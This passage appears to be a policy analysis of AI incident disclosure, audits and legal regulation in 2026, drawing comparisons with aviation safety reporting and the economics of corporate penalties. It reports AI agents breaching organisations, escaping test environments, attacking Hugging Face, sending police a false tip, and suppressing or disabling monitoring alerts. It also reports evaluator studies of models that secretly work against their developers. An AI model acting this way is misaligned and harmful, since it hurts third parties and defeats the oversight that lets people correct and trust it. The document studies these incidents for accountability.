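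OpenAI would pass such a test of detection on the wiki episode, since its officials knew about it before the researchers published. But the officials had chosen not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. A detection audit therefore also needs to check what the company did with the incidents it found.

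### How aviation protects people who report

American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

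The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving and analysing reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity in more than two million reports.

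Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has not committed another in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a lack of competence. The FAA may still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

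Protection of this kind greatly increases reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected those who reported. In the first year controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network. Most of the increase came from incidents that would previously have gone unreported.

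It is harder to show that these systems prevent crashes. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and warning equipment also contributed. NASA cautions that its reports cannot measure how often a problem occurs, because they are voluntary. They are better suited to finding hazards, such as a confusing chart or two airports that pilots mistake for each other.

AI developers could copy parts of this system, but their staff have different reasons to stay silent. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence. An AI engineer has no licence and is more likely to fear an employer, so protection from dismissal would matter more than immunity from a regulator. Removing names would also often fail to hide the company, because there are so few leading developers. Anyone who read a report about hundreds of agents attacking a software platform in July 2026 would know which company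 it concerned.

The FAA runs a separate programme for airlines as companies, which may be a closer comparison. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and adopts a lasting correction that the FAA accepts. The FAA can inspect the airline afterwards, but no agency has comparable access to all the leading AI developers, so a similar amnesty for them would rely much more on trust.

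### What the developers disclosed in 2026

The table gives the timing of five incidents or groups of incidents. The first two are from the six cases OpenAI published with its framework in September. Their dates come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

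| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file during a test | October 2025 | OpenAI, 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| OpenAI agents share files on the public internet | April 2026 | OpenAI, 16 September | About 5 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to 4 months |
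| OpenAI agents post on the German wiki | From 24 May 2026 | Independent researchers, 4 September | About 15 weeks |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 3 days; 8 days |

Apart from the Hugging Face attack, the delays lasted months, although OpenAI and Anthropic have more safety staff than most developers. The companies may have spent part of that time finding the incidents in old records. That would explain Anthropic's delay better than OpenAI's silence about the wiki, because OpenAI already knew about it. OpenAI also acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages.

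Delayed reporting matters most to the people whose systems an agent has entered, because they may not know they need to check what it read or changed until the developer tells them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. In early September, OpenAI was still notifying outside parties that its models had affected in ways it considered less significant.

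OpenAI was quicker to disclose contact with American government websites in late September, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said its models had read only public information and had not compromised the systems (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by then, so the disclosure is weak evidence of what it would do without that scrutiny.

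Other developers have also disclosed incidents. Meta found that its systems had broken into places they should not have, and the Chinese developer Moonshot reported an incident months after it happened. In September, Google and other companies confirmed that agents had escaped from test environments. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes how, in October, Anthropic's models tried to enter government sites and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

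Developers tended to make disclosures after incidents had been exposed. Anthropic reported its breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI published its framework twelve days after the researchers revealed the wiki episode. Developers may have searched their records because of another company's incident, which is how a reporting system should work. They may also have waited until disclosure was less embarrassing. Dated internal logs would distinguish between these explanations.

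The totals are even harder to interpret than the dates. OpenAI published six cases in September and warned that the list was incomplete and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. It later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, in The National Law Review, describes a court filing in which Florida claims that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of cases of models bypassing guardrails or otherwise misbehaving. Without a common definition of an incident, a developer with broad criteria could easily report a thousand times as many as one with narrow criteria.

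### Developers that have reported nothing

None of these accounts reports that xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai disclosed an escape or a similar breach. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ends in early June, also found no public incident reports from Mistral. These developers may have had no such incidents, failed to notice the ones they had, or noticed them and not disclosed them.

A developer that reports no incidents should reassure outsiders more if it monitors its models well. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a developer had an escape during the year. A developer with strong monitoring would detect and disclose an escape 80 per cent of the time, and one with weak monitoring only 10 per cent. If the strong developer reports nothing, the chance that it had an escape falls from 60 to 23 per cent. If the weak developer reports nothing, the chance falls only to 57 per cent.

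A less capable developer may deserve a lower starting estimate, since its agents may be unable to break out of a test or may spend less time running. If that estimate is 20 per cent, the weak developer's silence reduces it only to 18 per cent, so silence is still almost uninformative. The institute did not find a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is a reason to give xAI's silence little weight.

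Outsiders may find problems that a developer has not reported. In October, Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Cohere competes with Alibaba, so an independent laboratory should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. Other companies can run such tests on models they can obtain, but they cannot examine what happens inside xAI or Mistral before a release.

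### The consequences of known incidents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents themselves. Two weeks after confirming the inquiry, the FTC sent the two companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

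A company that had noticed no incidents, or disclosed none, gave the FTC less reason to investigate it. But Anthropic and OpenAI also sell some of the most capable models, which is reason enough to start with them, and the FTC planned to send demands later to other organisations, including some that had not disclosed incidents.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

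The 31-page complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's disclosures. The company gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which exceeds what it had told the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred the difference when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

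California's complaint also cites two pieces of research that OpenAI published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published a finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them.

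But the state is also suing over what OpenAI did not disclose. It accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. The company also complains that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. In September, Bonta had said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

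The state asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be no more than $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each misled customer as a violation. California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Either could matter much more to a company valued at over a trillion dollars.

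Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, through the exchange of evidence before a trial. That evidence could show how OpenAI counted the 80 cases, how many its own monitors found, and how long each case took to reach someone senior. Much of this would probably stay private if the two sides settled early.

### Deterring harm and deterring reports

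Although penalties give developers a reason to prevent incidents, they can also discourage developers from looking for them. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) analyses this conflict. Monitoring staff deters some crimes but also uncovers others, for which the government can then punish the company. If this added risk of punishment is large enough, the company may do better by monitoring less.

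Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed part of a solution in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If a wrongdoer has a one in ten chance of being caught and would then pay 10 units, the expected penalty is 1 unit. If the government charges wrongdoers who report themselves slightly less than 1 unit, they have a reason to report, and the expected penalty for breaking the rule barely falls.

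The table applies this reasoning to Aldgate and Brook. Each has 50 incidents, of which Aldgate reports 40 and Brook reports 5. Outsiders find one in ten of each developer's unreported incidents.

| Penalty per reported incident | Penalty per unreported incident that outsiders find | Aldgate's expected total | Brook's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 47.5 |
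| 1 | 20 | 60 | 95 |

If the government penalises only reported incidents, Aldgate pays eight times as much as Brook. The rule also gives Brook little incentive to become safer, because preventing an average incident saves it only 0.1 units. With a penalty of 10 for unreported incidents, the two developers pay the same, but Aldgate is still worse off because of what it spends on monitoring.

Halving the penalty for reported incidents makes monitoring worthwhile if it costs less than 17.5 units. It also weakens deterrence, since preventing an average incident saves Aldgate 0.6 units instead of 1. Doubling the penalty for unreported incidents avoids that problem and gives Brook a stronger reason both to monitor and to prevent harm. This only works if the penalty applies to incidents that Brook failed to notice as well as those it hid, because otherwise Brook could still avoid the penalty by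 not monitoring.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that outside pressure can increase disclosure, at least for a while. The company created its reporting framework after others exposed its silence, and after Bonta opened his investigation, it published the research that California cites.

Developers that have not yet built good monitoring are probably at greater risk of avoiding the search for incidents. OpenAI cannot easily stop looking while states, the FTC and the public are watching it. Mistral or xAI could decide not to keep a detailed log because it would mainly help a future plaintiff. Legal reporting duties can reduce this temptation, but a duty to report known incidents does not by itself make a company look for them.

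California's court could limit the damage by basing any penalty on missing safeguards, misleading claims and late notice, and by giving credit for incidents that OpenAI reported promptly. Aviation regulators make a similar distinction. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outside victim and would resemble an accident, for which a pilot gets no immunity. The wiki episode would be closer to the inadvertent violations that regulators forgive, but OpenAI would have lost that protection by not reporting it within ten days.

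## Admission rules, outside audits and legal minimums

A safety scheme can keep weak developers out until they improve, have outsiders audit them, or rely on laws that bind them whether or not they join. In late 2026, AI developers and governments tried all three at once.

### Strict founders or a broad start

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that an agreement among states will usually demand more if it starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits others later, once they want something similar. An agreement that includes everyone from the start has to satisfy its most reluctant members.

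In reply, Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) showed that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join without reducing what the others do. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

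Suppose five developers would accept testing rules no stricter than 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2 respectively on a ten-point scale, and that each would test at level 1 if it joined no scheme.

| Design | Level at each developer | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Two strict founders, nobody else | 8, 8, 1, 1, 1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| The same scheme after two more developers accept its rule | 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
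| A different duty for each developer | 9, 8, 4, 3, 2 | 5.2 | 2 |

The strict start gives the highest average if others follow, but a lower average than different duties if they don't. It also leaves the last developer at level 1 while that developer stays out, and this gap matters most for preventing misuse. Different duties avoid the gap but give each developer a reason to understate what it would accept.

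For AI, it would be safer to base a developer's duties on what its model can do than on how weak its institutions are. If Brook had lighter duties because it has no evaluators, the lightest duties would fall on the developer most likely to have an accident. Once Brook's model is as capable as Aldgate's, Brook could instead be required to have it tested the same way, and pay an outside laboratory to run the test.

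### The planned standards authority

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body even before Anthropic's chief executive called publicly for coordination in September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would likely write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but nothing confirms that they have.

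The three founders hold the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, and Downs and colleagues would recommend starting with strict members. But all three have loosened their promises to pause, so they are strict only compared with other developers. Nobody has published the terms on which others could join, or the majority that members would need to relax a standard. If a simple majority were enough, three reluctant newcomers and one wavering founder could vote to relax the standards that the founders set.

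The companies are modeling the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and has powers that the new body would lack. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business, and a federal agency approves FINRA's rules. The planned authority's founders have not set out any enforcement powers. In the earlier membership example, expulsion deterred nominal members much less than a fine did, and expulsion from a body that nobody has to join would be a mild penalty.

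The founders first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that as recently as July the government was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) argues from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

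That seems right for enforcement but less so for expertise, because the companies employ many of the people who know how to test an advanced model. A private body could write good tests, and a regulator could then make them compulsory for all developers, including those outside the authority.

### The White House Accord and the Paris text

A broader group signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the signatories as President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, give an internal team the power to check that monitoring, engage an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

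On paper, this describes Aldgate. The accord matters most for a company such as xAI, which has a failing grade for governance and is not a founder of the authority. Anthropic already had some form of almost everything it promised.

The accord creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

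The accord's content may be a bigger weakness than its legal status. The outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with three weak controls that all work would pass, while one with thirty ambitious controls would have to explain why two of them failed. The accord also sets no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two clean reports might mean quite different things.

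At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January. The deadlines are useful because outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor. But four weeks is little time to choose one carefully, and the auditor is due a month before the standards it is supposed to check.

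On 9 November, the French presidency announced a third text, which governments and seven companies supported. Its signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Libnanews (2026). The developers committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Independent assessments are to cover both malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory is to hold the non-sensitive results.

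| | Standards authority (planned) | White House Accord | Paris text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | The same three, with Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Seven, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Outside check | Would certify auditors | Each company engages its own auditor or evaluator | Independent assessments |
| Publication | Not settled | No promise to publish | Directory of non-sensitive results |
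| Timetable | Launch by early 2027 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Penalty | Not set out | None announced | None announced |

Mistral's signature on the Paris text is the most interesting one because strict entry rules would have excluded the company. But Mistral has already missed the Seoul deadline without penalty. The directory could help if it showed an empty entry for each developer that had submitted nothing.

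### What an outside checker can see

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators get much more access than customers do. Depending on the task, they can use models saved partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers who built them.

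Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will see flagged behaviour and records of when staff intervened. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine models during training to help find and correct faults.

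This access addresses a weakness of earlier testing. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can record how it behaves on a test, but the model may recognise the test. An evaluator with the training data and intervention records can look for the same fault where the model had no reason to expect a test. METR's work on monitoring could also help establish how many incidents OpenAI misses.

None of the four tasks, as ITPro describes them, covers OpenAI's decisions to release a model. At Brook, an evaluator with this access would probably find that the model can help a novice make a weapon, but might not discover that a manager with a bonus at stake doesn't pass the finding on. To discover that, an auditor needs the committee's minutes, the objections staff raised, and a record of who overruled them. The accord lets a company engage an "auditor or evaluator", so a signatory could meet its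 terms by commissioning excellent studies of its models without having anyone examine the company itself.

Government testing is another check, and it covers a less mature developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind before release, as well as earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are voluntary, and they too concern models.

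### Who pays and who may publish

ITPro's account of the OpenAI agreements does not mention payment. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators, is a commercial company whose shareholders include Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that invested in 2025.

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can also replace it, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften its reports. Suppose an evaluator earns 4 units a year from a developer and expects a harsh report to carry a 50 per cent chance of losing the contract. The expected loss from a harsh report is then 2 units. If a softened report has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would do 10 units of damage to the evaluator's reputation, the expected loss from softening is only 1 unit. If someone else chose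 and paid the evaluator, it would have no contract with the developer to lose.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, supports this reasoning. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's intentions.

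Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal inspired the planned authority, expects industry to provide most of its funding because testing requires expensive staff and computing power, The Straits Times reports. Industry funding need not repeat Gujarat's original problem. The authority could charge every member a compulsory fee and assign the auditors itself, so that no developer could dismiss an auditor for giving it a bad report.

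Philanthropy can make an organisation dependent on a developer's founders even if it has no contract with the developer. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the sole funders of AI safety organisations, and that this discourages criticism. The center led a public statement against Anthropic, and its claim about funding is too strong if taken literally, because governments and other foundations also pay for safety research. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company's listing made those gifts far larger.

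Independent evaluators need the right to publish, or their findings may not reach the people who can use them. OpenAI has promised reports from its evaluators, and Goodfire will publish its findings even though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. These commitments matter less than whether an evaluator can publish a damaging result without OpenAI's consent, and who decides what is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI has good reason to withhold a working method for defeating its safeguards, but it should not be able to conceal that one exists.

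Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and audits that could block a model's deployment. An auditor with that power would provide an independent check, which even the leading developers may lack. It would also face more pressure to approve models, since each refusal could delay a product worth billions.

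### What the four legal texts require

Three American states and the European Union have turned some of these norms into legal minimums, which bind every developer the law covers. The state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. The table follows CSIS's comparison, and its American dates come from Tam's *United States*, a summary of the new laws.

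| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 | 2025, as a voluntary code |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, from developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Developers of covered models, with some duties for outside evaluators | Signatories with models of at least 10²⁵ operations, or smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates |
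| Outside check | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory | Compulsory, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

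California's law has applied to developers since January 2026, although CSIS gives a start date a year later than Tam does. The law also imposes some lighter duties, including incident reporting, on developers below the revenue limit.

Each text requires a covered developer to write a safety framework, assess severe risks, take measures against them and report serious incidents. Reporting deadlines are uniform within each jurisdiction, so a developer cannot delay disclosing an incident that meets the legal definition by calling it a research matter. But the American definitions start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the agents' visits to a German wiki fell far below that scale. The European definition covers more kinds of incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches.

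The state laws leave the most important choices to the developer. They require a company to describe its own thresholds and safeguards, and California then holds the company to what it wrote. The laws do not set the level of biological or cyber capability at which a company must withhold a model.

Legislators have found outside evaluations the hardest requirement to keep. Drafts of both the California and New York bills made them compulsory, but legislators removed the requirement before the final texts. CSIS attributes its removal in New York to fierce opposition. The European code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model closely resembles one already judged safe, or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the code's technical measures on risk, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

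### Why punishing broken promises can reward vague ones

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. This rule seems fair, but it makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one.

Suppose Aldgate makes ten firm promises and has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking each one. It should expect half a violation a year, or up to $500,000 in fines. Brook behaves identically but writes that it "may consider" nine of the ten measures. Only its one firm promise can lead to a fine, so it should expect at most $50,000. Aldgate could cut its expected fines by up to $450,000 a year by copying Brook's wording, without changing anything it does.

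The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released a month after SB 53 took effect, shows how this might work. OpenAI defended itself by calling its framework's wording ambiguous, and when the law holds a company to its own text, ambiguity is also a legal defence. In the same month, Anthropic turned some firm commitments into non-binding goals. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that SB 53 was a factor, but the law did nothing to discourage the change.

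This effect has limits. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, so a developer cannot leave out thresholds altogether, and a company that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also tiny for companies worth over a trillion dollars. Their lawyers probably worry more about embarrassment and the risk of a larger lawsuit, though these are also reasons for cautious wording.

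If a law required every developer to test whether a model helps novices with biological weapons, and to apply safeguards above a stated level, Brook would gain nothing by writing "may". But there is no settled way to measure that level, and legislators could easily write a bad test into law. The European approach is a compromise in which the developer chooses its thresholds, but the AI Office can ask whether the developer's measures are adequate under the AI Act, as well as whether it followed them.

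### The developers that size limits leave out

A limit based on training and revenue spares small companies the expense of compliance. It is also based on the assumption that small companies' models are less dangerous, an assumption that has become less reliable as cheaper models have come closer to the leading ones in capability. If Brook earned $300 million a year and trained a model as capable as Aldgate's, California would not require a safety framework from it.

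CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, exceeded the American limit of 10²⁶ operations. About fifteen more fell between that limit and the lower European one. Companies rarely publish their operation counts, so the true number above the American limit may be higher. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta updated their frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which suggests they expected the law to apply to them.

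California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the same problem when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest. An early draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose ways to deal with developers of such models, but legislators dropped that requirement. The EU can act faster because its AI Office can designate a smaller model without a new law.

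CSIS observes that state legislators enacted bills that resembled what leading companies already did, while more demanding bills failed. Such a law changes little at Anthropic and would achieve the most at developers with no safety framework, but a revenue threshold is most likely to exempt those developers.

Mistral is a partial exception. It signed the European code in 2025. Under the code, signatories whose models are large enough must write a framework and give it to the AI Office. They only have to publish a summary, and only if that helps reduce the risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public has never seen, which would satisfy a regulator but would not fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

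### When companies carry out what they promise

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how the law affects voluntary promises at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had told the federal environmental agency that they would police themselves. A facility was more likely to keep this promise if regulators closely watched it and its competitors. It was less likely to do so if it had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance.

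The last result suggests that self-regulation works worst for the companies that most need to improve, which is discouraging for developers like Brook. The finding on threats is relevant to OpenAI, which agreed to outside assessments while several governments were investigating it. However, Short and Toffel also found that frequent inspection helped, and they concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. AI developers have so far faced many threats after incidents but very little routine inspection.

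Enforcement of the new laws has barely begun. Of the three state laws, only California's framework duty has been in force long enough for anyone to break it, and no fine under it appears to be public. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's main claims relied on general nuisance and unfair competition laws. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026.

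Private plaintiffs have moved faster. Duball reports a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer fraud law. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, over the danger of losing control of AI. Courts can act against a developer of any size, but usually only once harm has occurred or is threatened, and a judgment may take years.

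The legal minimum may itself be unstable. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants to replace those laws with a light federal one. A federal law that sets minimum requirements would protect the norms better than one that limits how strict state rules can be, because a state could still tighten its rules after learning from an incident. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would set such a minimum. It also reports that advisers to Newsom have proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders. Neither plan had become law by the end of November.

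### Who gains from the rules

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. The planned authority's founders would write the tests their rivals have to pass and certify the auditors who apply them. Stricter standards might hurt Cohere more than others, because its framework scored lowest of the twelve published, but the objection does not depend on Gomez's motives.

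Fixed expenses also favour large companies. A $2 million audit takes 0.4 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 10 per cent from one earning $20 million. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, which produces the gap in coverage described above. It would be better to charge fees in proportion to revenue and base the duty to test on capability. A small developer with a dangerous model would then have to test it but would pay only part of the cost.

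A government can favour incumbents too. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers complained in August that the administration had not published its framework for evaluating models, which it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Developers who have not seen the framework cannot prepare for the tests. Regulators have a reason to keep the exact questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass, but they could publish the subjects and the pass marks.

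Antitrust law raises a related problem, because American courts generally accept industry standards, but an agreement among rivals to delay their products looks much more like an unlawful limit on competition. In 1980 the largest American maker of steel conduit and its allies packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who helped vote down approval of plastic conduit by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel maker could not escape antitrust liability by claiming it had only been trying to influence the law.

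A strict admission rule is therefore legally safer if the authority publishes its requirements, admits any developer that meets them, and gives outsiders a vote on technical standards. Joint pauses are harder to defend, but a law requiring every developer to wait at the same threshold would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying it instead of making an agreement. The founders chose to proceed without government oversight, which leaves them more exposed to this objection than FINRA is.

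### Developers abroad and open-weight models

No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord, and American rules could put careful companies at a disadvantage if foreign rivals ignored them. But the EU's rules depend on where a company offers its model, not on where it has its headquarters, so they can apply to DeepSeek as well as to Mistral. States can likewise make testing a condition of selling to their residents. Such rules give a foreign developer a commercial reason to comply in any market it wants to keep.

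Rules on market access have much less effect on a developer that gives its model away. A shutdown order like the one proposed in California would not cover copies that people had already downloaded, so outside testing would have to happen before release. Legislators could also put duties on the platforms that host models and the companies that rent out computing power. The bill that Newsom vetoed covered the operators of large computing clusters, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers.

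Developers of open-weight models can fairly object that they would need a stronger safety case than companies that keep control of equally capable models. The difference in risk justifies some of the extra burden, because a company can correct a fault in its own service for every user within hours, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can only publish a new version and hope that people use it. But open release also lets independent researchers examine a model without permission, which is more access than most outside evaluators get from a closed developer. A sensible rule would give credit for that openness while still requiring the test that must be done before release.
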